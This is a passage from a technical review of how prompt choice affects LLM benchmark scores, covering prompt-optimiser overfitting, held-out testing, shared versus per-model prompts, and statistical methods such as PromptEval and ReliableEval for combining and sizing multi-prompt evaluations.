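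*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a prompt becomes too specific. An optimiser that keeps correcting mistakes tends to add rules, and some of them cover only the cases it has just seen. When the task is counting objects, for example, it might add a broad rule, such as listing every item before giving the total, or a narrow one, such as counting tomatoes as vegetables. The narrow rule may fix one training question, but it makes the prompt longer and is useless for almost every other input.

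Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on GSM8K with an optimiser called TextGrad and tested them on two other sets of arithmetic word problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. With Phi-3.5, the tuned prompts scored 80.6% on SVAMP and 86.8% on MultiArith, while a plain request to reason step by step scored 90.4% and 97.0%. With three other models, the tuned and plain prompts scored within about one point of each other. But the prompts were tuned using answers from Qwen2.5-7B, so the loss with Phi-3.5 may come from the change of model rather than the change of dataset.

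Tuned prompts sometimes help on harder versions of a task. The researchers also tuned prompts on puzzles in which three people keep swapping objects, then tested them on versions with seven people. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 66.7% with the tuned prompts and 48.5% with the plain one. But on a logic puzzle with five objects, Llama-3-8B scored about ten points lower with the same optimiser than with the plain prompt.

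A tuned prompt can also transfer to other data almost perfectly. *TraceLLM* (2026) describes prompts for judging whether one software document is related to another, for example whether a test case covers a given requirement. A prompt tuned on a NASA dataset did about as well on data from a clinic's software as one tuned on the clinic's data. The prompt tuned on the clinic's data was a short yes-or-no question with nothing specific to clinics in it, which may be why it had no advantage.

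None of these results shows how often tuned prompts fail elsewhere in general. They do suggest a simple check, which is to read the winning prompt for rules that mention particular names, topics or answer formats from the tuning data.

### Splitting the data, and what that leaves unsolved

The international network of government evaluation bodies recommends the standard remedy, which is to tune the prompt on one set of questions and compute the final score on another. After tuning, the evaluator fixes the prompt, settings and grading rule, then runs the test once. Perez and colleagues also ask researchers to report every prompt they considered, how they chose among them, and how many times they ran the test, which should ideally be once.

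A random split can put questions from the same article in both the tuning set and the test set. A fact that the optimiser copied into the prompt could then help on both. Lumer and colleagues therefore kept all questions from an article together, so that the two sets had no topics in common.

The test set also has to be large enough. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of each run on 64 questions that the search had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But that error is still as large as many real gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions. When a dataset is too small for this, the evaluator can split it many times and average the results, as Zhang and colleagues did. Different splits may lead to different prompts, so the average measures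 how well the whole procedure of searching and choosing works.

Results from tuning sometimes hold on new data. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) describes prompts for extracting information from hospital discharge notes. The researchers refined the prompts on 150 notes and then ran them once on 150 others. Agreement between the prompts was about the same on both sets, but that doesn't show whether the extracted information was correct.

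A held-out test only works if nobody uses its result to make further choices. An evaluator who sees a disappointing score, changes the prompt and runs the test again is tuning the prompt to the test questions. An outsider can't check whether this happened. Developers may have run a public benchmark's questions hundreds of times, and earlier results on them may have influenced the wording of even a standard template. A benchmark's organisers can make repeated testing harder by keeping the test questions secret and limiting the number of submissions.

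Secrecy doesn't prevent inflation at the top of a leaderboard, because readers who look at the first row are selecting the highest score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation for SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had attempted the same 500 programming tasks. The method, which allows for correlated errors, draws random samples of the tasks, ranks the entries again on each sample, and measures how much the winners' scores in the samples exceed their scores on all the tasks. The two leaders had tied at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. During 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

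Splitting a single dataset also doesn't test whether a tuned prompt works on other datasets. To test that, the evaluator has to hold out a whole dataset, for example by tuning on one shop's reviews and testing on another's. Users without labelled examples still can't tune a prompt, however the evaluator splits the data. The evaluator can only state how many labelled examples the prompt search used and publish an untuned prompt's score next to the tuned one's.

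## Should every model get the same prompt?

An evaluator who compares several models has to decide whether to give them all the same prompt. One idea of fairness is to give every model identical input, just as every student in an exam gets the same paper. Another is to try equally hard to find a good prompt for each model, then compare the results.

Giving every model the same prompt takes little work and is easy to repeat, and nobody can accuse the evaluator of trying harder for one model. It also matches how models are used when people type the same request into whichever one they have. But the shared prompt may closely resemble one model's training data and be unfamiliar to another.

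Separate prompts avoid this problem, and they suit a company that will adapt its prompt to the model it buys. But the effort spent on each model's prompt is hard to measure and rarely equal. Suppose two models are equally good, and the true accuracy of each varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team tries 100 prompts on its own model and five on its rival's. With the multipliers from the previous section (2.51 and 1.16), its own model scores 2 × (2.51 − 1.16) = 2.7 points higher on average, even if the team measures every prompt's accuracy perfectly. Held-out data wouldn't expose this, because the team really did find a better prompt for its own model.

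### Shared prompts in HELM and OLMES

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, which tested 30 models with the same prompts. The researchers normally included five solved examples, used the same ones for every question in a task, and repeated each test with three different sets of examples. They treated prompts as written by users rather than optimised by the evaluator. In their view, it may be desirable for all models to work well with similar prompts.

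They also point out cases where using the same prompt is unfair. T0++ got five solved examples although its developers had designed it to work with none. Anthropic-LM, an early Anthropic model, scored 67.3% with one variant of a prompt for answering questions about a passage, but the same variant cut BLOOM's score from around 60% to 8.5%.

The form of a multiple-choice question mattered just as much. These are the scores of Anthropic-LM and OPT-175B, a base model from Meta, on the science questions of OpenbookQA:

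| Form of the question | OPT-175B | Anthropic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Cloze, corrected for each option's probability without the question | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Lettered options | 30.9% | 69.6% |

The models score about the same with either cloze form, but their scores differ by 39 points with lettered options. If each model gets the form that suits it best, Anthropic-LM leads by 11 points. Liang and colleagues wrote that this raised fundamental questions about when uniform standardisation is fair.

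OLMES was created because developers were testing the same models in different ways. On ARC-Challenge, Hugging Face's leaderboard had Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B almost tied, at 59.4% and 60.2%, while Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both evaluations used 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard used the cloze form and Meta used lettered options.

Gu and colleagues therefore kept nearly everything the same across models. Most prompts begin with "Question:" and end with "Answer:", and only the MMLU prompt keeps an extra line of instruction. Every model gets the same five examples, and the correction for answer length depends on the benchmark, not the model. Choosing the best correction for each model would have raised scores by about one point at most.

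The main exception is that each model keeps the better of its cloze and lettered scores, which is a small search with two attempts for every model. On OpenbookQA, this rule would compare OPT's 58.6% with Anthropic-LM's 69.6%. Llama 3 70B's two scores on ARC-Challenge are 69.0% and 93.7%, so requiring identical input would badly underestimate either the strong models or the weak ones.

OLMES scores each model on both the cloze and lettered forms and keeps the higher score, which makes models harder to compare. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 7B scores 54.2% with the cloze form and Llama 2 13B scores 67.3% with the lettered form, so part of that 13-point gap may come from the change of form. Keeping the higher score also adds a little luck, at most about 0.8 points on 1,000 questions at 70% accuracy. OLMES covers only base models and multiple-choice questions, where two forms are enough to avoid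 the worst mismatches between model and prompt. Chat models and open-ended tasks allow many more choices of prompt.

### Do good prompts carry over?

If the best prompt for one model were also the best for the others, the two ideas of fairness would lead to the same prompt. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested this in *Mind Your Format* with 21 models, mostly base models, on four text-classification datasets. They built templates from four parts: a label for the input, a label for the answer, a separator between the two, and a separator between solved examples. This gave 168 or 216 possible templates, depending on the dataset.

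They ran 30 random templates on each of the 19 base models, with two solved examples, and listed each model's ten best templates. For each pair of models, they divided the number of templates on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio exceeded 0.5 for only a few pairs, and it was often low even for models from the same family. They concluded that a template that works well for one model can easily be one of the worst for another.

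The 0.5 threshold is strict, since two lists of ten must share seven templates to exceed it. Sharing six gives 6/14, or 0.43. Two random lists would share about three, so a pair of models could agree much more than chance would predict and still score below 0.5. The studies of prompt rankings also found that templates of similar quality change places by chance. The result rules out a single best template for every model, but many templates may still be decent for most models.

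Voronov and colleagues think evaluators can make comparisons reliable by either averaging over several templates or using the best template for each setting. They also tried giving each model the same question in five templates and averaging its probabilities for each answer. On a sentiment dataset, this raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 83% to 95% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 1. This method treats every model the same way but requires five times as many calls.

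More recent studies mostly move a tuned prompt from one model to another, and their results are mixed:

- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 as well. The gains were largest on DeepSeek-V3, and a few prompts did worse than the original on another model.
- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by 1.4 points on average, on 400 questions about whether one text implies another.
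- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes few-shot prompts shortened for one of six models. They usually worked on the others, but at temperature zero the prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five.
- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving a tuned prompt to another model raised its average score on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 cases and lowered it in 16. One prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.

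Tuned prompts seem to contain some advice that would help almost any model and some that helps only the model they were tuned on. The balance depends on the task. Tuning a prompt on one of the competing models and then giving it to all of them may raise every score and still favour that model.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Google's comparison of its Gemini Ultra model with OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how much the choice of method can matter. In *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, Google published MMLU scores for both models under four methods:

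| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Most probable answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 answers with reasoning | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 answers with reasoning, "uncertainty-routed" | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Google proposed the last method itself. The model writes 32 chains of reasoning, and if enough of them agree, the method uses the majority answer. Otherwise it uses the model's most probable answer without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement separately for each model, using validation questions.

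GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points with five examples and trails by 2.7 with uncertainty routing. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 0.3 points. Sampling error therefore can't explain the reversal. The 0.2-point difference in the second row is a tie.

The last row looks fair by the standard of equal effort, since both models got the same method and each had its own threshold. But a developer is likely to notice and keep a method that helps its own model. Compared with using the 32 answers alone, routing added five points to Gemini Ultra's score and nothing to GPT-4's.

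The headline comparison was less even. The report compares Gemini Ultra's 90.04%, obtained with the routed method, to a previous best of 86.4%, which GPT-4 scored with five examples. It also describes Gemini Ultra as the first model to exceed the 89.8% estimated for human experts, which is true only with the routed method. Google published the other scores too, so a careful reader could see these differences.

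Google's table lists the smaller Gemini Pro at 79.1% with eight chains of reasoning, next to GPT-3.5 at 70% with five examples. Gemini Pro scored 71.8% when it was also given five examples. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an outside test, found Gemini Pro slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The same optimiser for every model

One way to make effort more equal is to run the same automatic prompt search on every model. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, using HELM and DSPy, a framework that lets a program change a prompt's instruction and solved examples. They tested six models on seven benchmarks. Three were MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K. The other four were medical and covered calculations from patient notes (MedCalc-Bench), errors in clinical texts (Medec) and exam questions (HeadQA and MedBullets).

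They compared five prompting methods:

- HELM's zero-shot prompt, with no request for reasoning
- the same instruction in DSPy's layout
- DSPy's layout with a request to reason step by step
- BFRS, which searches for good solved examples
- MIPROv2, which searches for instructions and examples together

BFRS (Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search) first runs the model on training questions and saves those the model answers well, along with its outputs, as candidate examples. It then puts random sets of up to three examples into the prompt, scores each set on separate validation questions, and returns the best set after 16 trials.

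MIPROv2 collects examples in the same way. A language model then proposes instructions based on a summary of the dataset, the examples and the results so far. After each trial, the program updates a statistical estimate of which combinations of instruction and examples score well, and uses it to choose the next combination. MIPROv2 ran 13 trials. Neither optimiser had access to the test questions, and both kept the request for reasoning.

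These are the average scores over the seven benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy layout | With reasoning | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
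| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

The average score across all six models rose from 60.5% with HELM's prompt to 66.2% with the request for reasoning, and to 66.3% with the two optimisers. So nearly all of the gain came from one generic sentence that needs no labelled data. The optimisers' prompts also added about 1,800 tokens to each question, while the request for reasoning added 164.

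Aali and colleagues report that the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model got its best method. But when scores are averaged over all seven, the six models rank in the same order under every method in the table.

They describe three of the reversals in detail. Adding the scores with the shared request for reasoning shows where the reversals come from:

| Benchmark | Models | HELM prompt | Shared request for reasoning | Each model's best method |
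|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 76.3 / 77.1 | 79.7 / 76.2 | 80.6 / 78.4 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 / 84.0 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3-mini | 21.0 / 34.0 | 35.3 / 34.2 | 35.3 / 34.7 |

In all three pairs, the ranking had already reversed when both models received the same request for reasoning. These examples are therefore better evidence that changing a shared prompt can change the ranking than that each model needs its own prompt.

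Many of the confidence intervals overlap. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Claude scores 80.6% ± 2.4 points and o3-mini 78.4% ± 3.1. On GSM8K, GPT-4o has a clear lead with reasoning, but Gemini's lead without it was not clear. On MedCalc-Bench, adding reasoning turns o3-mini's clear lead into a tie. On none of the three benchmarks does a clear lead for one model become a clear lead for the other. Because the models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question could detect smaller differences.

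The scores in the "best method" column are also slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best of five methods by test score. If the methods were equally good, and accuracy and correlation were the same as in the earlier examples, picking the highest score would add about 0.8 points on a 1,000-question test. Claude's final lead on MedCalc-Bench is smaller than that, at 0.6 points.

Even using the same optimiser for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment. On MMLU-Pro, the optimiser had only 35 validation questions, so a prompt's validation score had a standard error of nearly 8 points. The prompt MIPROv2 selected for Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on the test, compared with 64.7% for HELM's prompt. This was probably bad luck in the search, and a rerun might have lowered a different model's score instead.

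The choice of optimiser can change the ranking too. On MMLU-Pro, where the researchers also ran GEPA, Gemini 2.0 Flash beats GPT-4o by 75.3% to 68.7% with MIPROv2, but GPT-4o wins by 73.2% to 69.5% with GEPA. An evaluator could use the same optimiser on both models and claim equal effort, but the winner would depend on which optimiser they chose.

### Models that reason without being asked

A prompt that doesn't mention reasoning can give a reasoning model an advantage, even when every model gets the same prompt. o3-mini reasons whether or not it is asked to, while HELM's zero-shot prompt gave the other five models little reason to. Asking for reasoning raised GPT-4o's average from 59.7% to 65.7% and left o3-mini's almost unchanged (73.2% and 72.7%). Readers may disagree about whether a reasoning model's advantage is unfair, since somebody who types a bare question gets the benefit too.

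Some evaluators change the wording for this reason. SimpleBench is a set of 213 trick questions and everyday puzzles with six answer options each. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* lists the benchmark's two prompts. The standard prompt calls the model an expert at reasoning, tells it to think step by step, and sets a format for the final answer. The version for OpenAI's o-series drops the request to think step by step and tells the model not to add extra formatting to the final answer. The sampling temperature also differs, because users can't set it for those models.

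This difference between the prompts seems harmless. Both versions are meant to make the model reason before giving a letter, and o3-mini's results suggest that keeping the request to reason would have changed little. Removing it from every prompt to make them identical would have done more harm, since the older models relied on it.

For reasoning models, differences in settings create more inequality than differences in prompts. With the same prompt, o3-mini's GPQA scores at low and high effort differed by almost ten points, and one company's "high" setting may not use as much computation as another's. An evaluator who wants equal conditions would have to fix a budget in tokens, money or time, and each could favour a different model.

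### When the scaffold writes part of the prompt

Because the scaffold writes much of what an agent's model reads, two agents that get the same request can still have very different input.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, when its scaffold used compaction. Compaction preserves the information relevant to the task as the interaction grows longer. Testing the model without it would have underestimated its ability, even if every competing model had used the same scaffold.

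OpenAI recommends different set-ups for different claims. To show the best a system can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget for that system. To show that one system beats another, they should fix the tasks, grading and budget, and use one shared scaffold or a small set of standard ones chosen in advance. They can also compare systems that each have their own optimised scaffold, as long as the report labels this a comparison of systems. OpenAI thinks building a scaffold for every task and system would be ideal for getting the best performance, but is currently impractical.

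It cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as a good example of a fixed set-up. METR uses the same tasks, the same grading and a few reusable scaffolds for all the models it reports together. When it expanded its tasks and moved to different evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models.

OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared scaffold for coding agents. It also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, because users are likely to work with them there. Using Codex makes sense for measuring OpenAI's models, but it is less obviously neutral for comparing them with others, since OpenAI's models may have been trained more with its tools. Running every model in several developers' scaffolds would show whether this affects the comparison.

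Token budgets raise the same difficulty. OpenAI cites a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A comparison at 10 million tokens could rank two agents differently from one at 100 million. OpenAI recommends reporting tokens, cost and time, and, where evaluators can repeat attempts, the expected cost per success.

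### Reporting a common and a tuned score

An evaluator can report two scores for each model, one with a common prompt and one with a prompt tuned for that model. In the study by Aali and colleagues, o3-mini leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 6.1 points with HELM's prompt but by 3.4 with each model's best method, because Claude gains 5.0 points and o3-mini only 2.3. Which lead matters depends on whether the reader plans to tune the prompt. Each model's gain shows how many points a user loses by not tuning.

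Publishing two scores for a model doesn't prevent its developer from promoting the higher one. Google published Gemini Ultra's score with five examples but still led with the 90.04% it got using another method. Readers can avoid being misled only if both scores appear together, in a table where each column uses the same method for every model.

The tuned score also needs rules, or the team that searches hardest will have an advantage. An independent evaluator could fix the optimiser, the labelled data and the number of trials, then run the search on every model. This needn't be expensive, as the most expensive search by Aali and colleagues cost less than $10. But the results with MIPROv2 and GEPA show that one optimiser isn't enough when models' scores are close. The evaluator should also run the search several times, because each result depends partly on luck.

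Liang and colleagues suggested that developers state how evaluators should test their models. Evaluators could then use what developers know without having to search for a good prompt themselves. The statement, which might recommend a system prompt and reasoning setting, should be public and apply to all tasks of a given kind. If developers could submit a separate prompt for each benchmark, they would have a reason to tune it to that benchmark.

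The score under a common prompt also depends on an arbitrary choice. Every model could be given either HELM's prompt or the same prompt with a request for reasoning, and a different model came first on MMLU-Pro under each. An evaluator who uses one prompt for every model treats them equally, but may still have picked a prompt that happens to suit the winner.

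## How should scores from several prompts be combined, and how many prompts are enough?

An evaluator who runs a model with several prompts gets several scores, but most readers want one or two numbers. Here are two invented models with five scores each, in percent:

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Maximum | Minimum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80, 79, 78, 78, 75 | 78 | 78 | 80 | 75 | 1.9 |
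| Model B | 86, 82, 76, 72, 64 | 76 | 76 | 86 | 64 | 8.6 |

Model B wins by six points on the maximum. Model A wins by two points on the mean and by 11 on the minimum.

Model A's higher mean is weak evidence that it is the better model. If the five prompts are a random sample of what users write, the choice of prompts alone gives Model B's mean a standard error of 8.6/√5 = 3.8 points. Another five prompts could easily put Model B ahead.

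The maximum and minimum scores depend on how many prompts the evaluator tried. Quantiles avoid this problem. The 5% quantile is the score that 5% of prompts fall at or below, and adding prompts makes the estimate more precise without steadily lowering it. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low end for a user who knows nothing about prompting. Five prompts are far too few to estimate that low end, since five random prompts have only a 23% chance of including one from the worst 5%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 random prompts.

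### One number for peak and average

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued that the right summary depends on who will use it. They recommended the maximum (MaxP) to developers who will build one fixed prompt into a product, and the average (AvgP) to developers who are presenting a new model. For somebody choosing a model for many different tasks, they combined the two:

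$$Sat = 1 - (MaxP - AvgP) \qquad \text{and} \qquad CPS = Sat \times MaxP$$

The saturation score, *Sat*, is close to 1 when the average prompt does nearly as well as the best one. The combined performance score, *CPS*, multiplies saturation by the best result. Model A scores 0.80 with its best prompt and 0.78 on average, so its saturation is 1 − (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.98 and its combined score is 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784. Model B has a saturation of 0.90 and a combined score of 0.774, slightly below Model A's.

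The combined score can hide how much a model's results vary between prompts. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best prompt and 17% on average, which gives a combined score of 0.32. A model that scored 32% with every prompt would get the same combined score. The formula can also penalise improvement. If Model B's average stayed at 76% while its best score rose from 86% to 95%, its combined score would fall slightly, from 0.774 to 0.770. Publishing the best score and the average separately takes hardly any more space and avoids both problems.

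The study behind these formulas was the first large test of rankings under many instructions. It covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million graded answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote most of the instructions. A manual check left about 240 per task for a benchmark of simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and 175 per task for a benchmark of harder reasoning tasks. On the simple tasks, the models' rankings differed quite a lot from one instruction to another. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among many rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was between 0.27 and 0.54. On the reasoning tasks, it was between 0.63 and 0.87.

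How the models compared also depended on how their scores were combined. On the simple tasks, models based on LLaMA had maximum scores across instructions that matched those of models based on T5, an older Google model. Their average scores were lower than the T5 models' because they scored near zero on many instructions. Fixed rules graded all the answers, so some of those low scores may be due to the form of the answers.

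Mizrahi and colleagues tested each instruction on at most 100 questions, so the highest score is unreliable. If 240 instructions all had a true accuracy of 70%, and the errors in their scores had the correlation of 0.8 used in earlier examples, the highest score would still be about 5.7 points too high on average. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the highest-scoring prompt on new questions.

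They also found that 10–16% of the machine-written instructions were faulty, but removing these barely changed the models' rankings. An evaluator who reports averages over hundreds of prompts may therefore not need to read them all. This doesn't apply to the minimum score, because a single faulty prompt can determine it.

### Two meanings of "worst"

An evaluator can find the worst prompt for a whole benchmark, or find the worst prompt for each question and average the results. The second method can give a much lower score. In the earlier example with four questions and four versions of the prompt, the model scored 50% under every version. But it answered only one question correctly under all four versions, so using the worst prompt for each question gives a score of 25%. Using the best prompt for each question gives 75%.

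*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses the question-by-question method. The researchers took user requests from AlpacaEval, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and corrected these by hand. A GPT-4 judge compared each model's answers with those of a reference model, also a version of GPT-4. Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.2%. The average was 9.4% when only its worst result for each request was counted, and 54.9% when only its best was.

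An evaluator would get 9.4% only by happening to pick the worst of the 11 wordings for every request. The figure also depends on the number of wordings. With five per request, the worst results average 14.0% and the best 47.6%. Adding the eleventh wording still lowered the average of the worst results by about half a point. Random variation in the model's answers or the judge's verdicts may also account for part of the range.

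Finding the worst wording for each model seems to require running every wording on every model. When Cao and colleagues showed models two versions of a request and asked which would lead to the better answer, most did no better than guessing. Llama-2-70B-chat chose correctly in 59% of cases when one version was its best and the other its worst. Almost no wording was the worst for all seven models.

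Despite these limits, the question-by-question minimum is useful in safety tests because it shows which questions get a harmful answer under at least one ordinary wording. Reviewers can then read those answers.

### How precise is an average over prompts?

Suppose an evaluator tests *m* random prompts on *n* random questions, using every prompt with every question. The variance of the overall average is

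$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{PI}^2}{mn}$$

Here σ<sub>P</sub> is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies, and σ<sub>I</sub> is the standard deviation of the questions' average results. The last term covers the variation that arises because prompts suit some questions better than others, and random variation between runs. The evaluator can reduce each source of error only by averaging over more of whatever causes it.

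Say that σ<sub>P</sub> is 3 points, σ<sub>I</sub> is 35 and σ<sub>PI</sub> is 25, which fits a model with an accuracy of about 75%. With one prompt, the standard error can never fall below 3 points, however many questions the evaluator adds. Ten prompts cut this part of the error to 3/√10 = 0.95 points. The table compares five designs:

| Design | Model calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 500 questions | 500 | 3.6 points |
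| 1 prompt, 5,000 questions | 5,000 | 3.1 points |
| 10 prompts, each on the same 50 questions | 500 | 5.2 points |
| 10 prompts, each on a different 50 of 500 questions | 500 | 2.1 points |
| 10 prompts, each on the same 500 questions | 5,000 | 1.9 points |

The fourth design is the most efficient. It takes no more model calls than testing one prompt on 500 questions, and it is nearly as precise as the design that takes ten times as many. Mizrahi and colleagues used a similar method to keep down the cost of testing OpenAI's models, picking a random instruction for each question and repeating the whole test 20 times. The drawback is that each prompt is tested on only a few questions, so the evaluator learns the average accurately but very little about any single prompt.

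Evaluators often calculate the standard error from the questions alone, which with one prompt and 5,000 questions would give 0.6 points instead of 3.1. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested intervals calculated this way. He had three LLM judges grade 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, using five prompts each, and took the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt as the true value. With 2,000 pairs, a 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt contained that value only 78% of the time, because adding pairs narrowed the interval but didn't correct the error from using only one judge and one prompt.

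How much extra prompts help depends on the test. In Messing's test on 200 MMLU questions, accuracy under four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and differences between prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average, so more questions would help most. But Messing had left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many of the answers to it were cut off. Including that prompt and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would raise the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. An evaluator who saw only that figure might conclude that the model was very sensitive to wording, when the main problem was one badly designed prompt.

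In a safety test, Messing had three judges grade 141 answers from AILuminate, a benchmark by MLCommons, which funded his work. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, more than any other factor, and the wording of the judge's prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges with three prompts each, instead of one judge with one prompt, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons between models. If some judges favour some models, only adding judges reduces the resulting error.

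Repeating identical prompts is usually a poor use of calls. In Messing's MMLU test, sending every prompt three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for new questions and, once those ran out, new prompts. Some repeats are still needed to separate the effect of wording from random variation, especially on open-ended tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 11–34% of the variance in creative tasks to repeated runs of the same prompt.

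When two models get the same prompts and questions, part of the error cancels out, because a hard question lowers both scores. The remaining error comes from prompts suiting one model better than the other. Messing estimated this effect for agents from 17 models that had run the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in up to six scaffolds. Its standard deviation was 3.5 points, so a comparison of two models in a single scaffold has an error of about 5 points (3.5 × √2) from this source alone. The leaderboard's published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none were clearly separated once Messing included the variation between scaffolds.

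The variance formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of those the claim covers. Ten prompts that one person wrote in an afternoon are not a random sample, so the formula will underestimate the error. The estimate of σ<sub>P</sub> is also rough when there are few prompts. With ten prompts, the true value could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and with four, from 0.6 to 3.7 times.

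### PromptEval: 100 prompts for the price of two

To find quantiles, the evaluator needs a score for each of many prompts, which is expensive. A typical MMLU subject has about 250 questions, so 100 templates would take about 25,000 calls. PromptEval, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates all 100 scores from a small sample of those calls:

1. The evaluator sets a budget, for example 200 calls, and chooses pairs of templates and questions. Each time, the program picks one of the templates it has used least, then one of the least-used questions that this template has not yet met.
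2. The model answers, and the grader marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The program fits a statistical model in which every template *i* has a strength θ<sub>i</sub> and every question *j* has a difficulty β<sub>j</sub>:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

4. For each template, it keeps the real results for the questions it tried and fills in the predicted probabilities for the rest. The average is the template's estimated score.
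5. It sorts the 100 estimated scores and reads off the median and other quantiles.

With 200 calls, each template is tested on only two questions, so a simple average could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval does better because each result also gives information about the question's difficulty, which helps estimate the other templates' scores. More complex versions also use features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical representation of its text, so that similar templates get similar estimates.

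The researchers tested the method on three benchmarks with complete results, using budgets of 200 to 1,600 calls per task. On MMLU, 200 calls is about 0.8% of the number needed for the complete results. This was often enough to estimate the median accurately, but the 5% and 95% quantiles usually needed more. The researchers estimated that accurate quantiles over 100 templates on MMLU require about as many calls as two ordinary single-prompt evaluations.

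PromptEval was also applied to 100 prompts for an LLM judge, using about 2% of the 80,500 possible calls. For the four models being judged, quantiles estimated from simple averages were off by a mean of 6.5 to 7.7 points, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 for the version of PromptEval that represents each template's text numerically. The order of the four models changed under 36% of the judge prompts.

The statistical model assumes that a better template helps on every question. Sadrieh's findings conflict with this assumption, since most of the variation on individual examples came from the combination of template and example. The tests suggest that averages over many questions can still be accurate, but the predictions for individual questions deserve less trust. The version described here also needs answers that are either right or wrong, though the researchers have an extension for other bounded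 scores.

Their full MMLU results, which cover 15 open-weight models, are reassuring about overall rankings, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. But chance alone would produce a gap of about 6.5 points between the best and worst of 100 equally good templates, assuming 250 questions, 70% accuracy and the usual correlation of 0.8.

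### ReliableEval: how many prompts?

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, take the opposite approach. Instead of estimating many prompts from little data, they work out how many prompts an evaluator needs to run in full. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error and how often the result may exceed it. They suggest one percentage point and 10%.
2. Define the possible variations, such as different instructions, option labels and solved examples.
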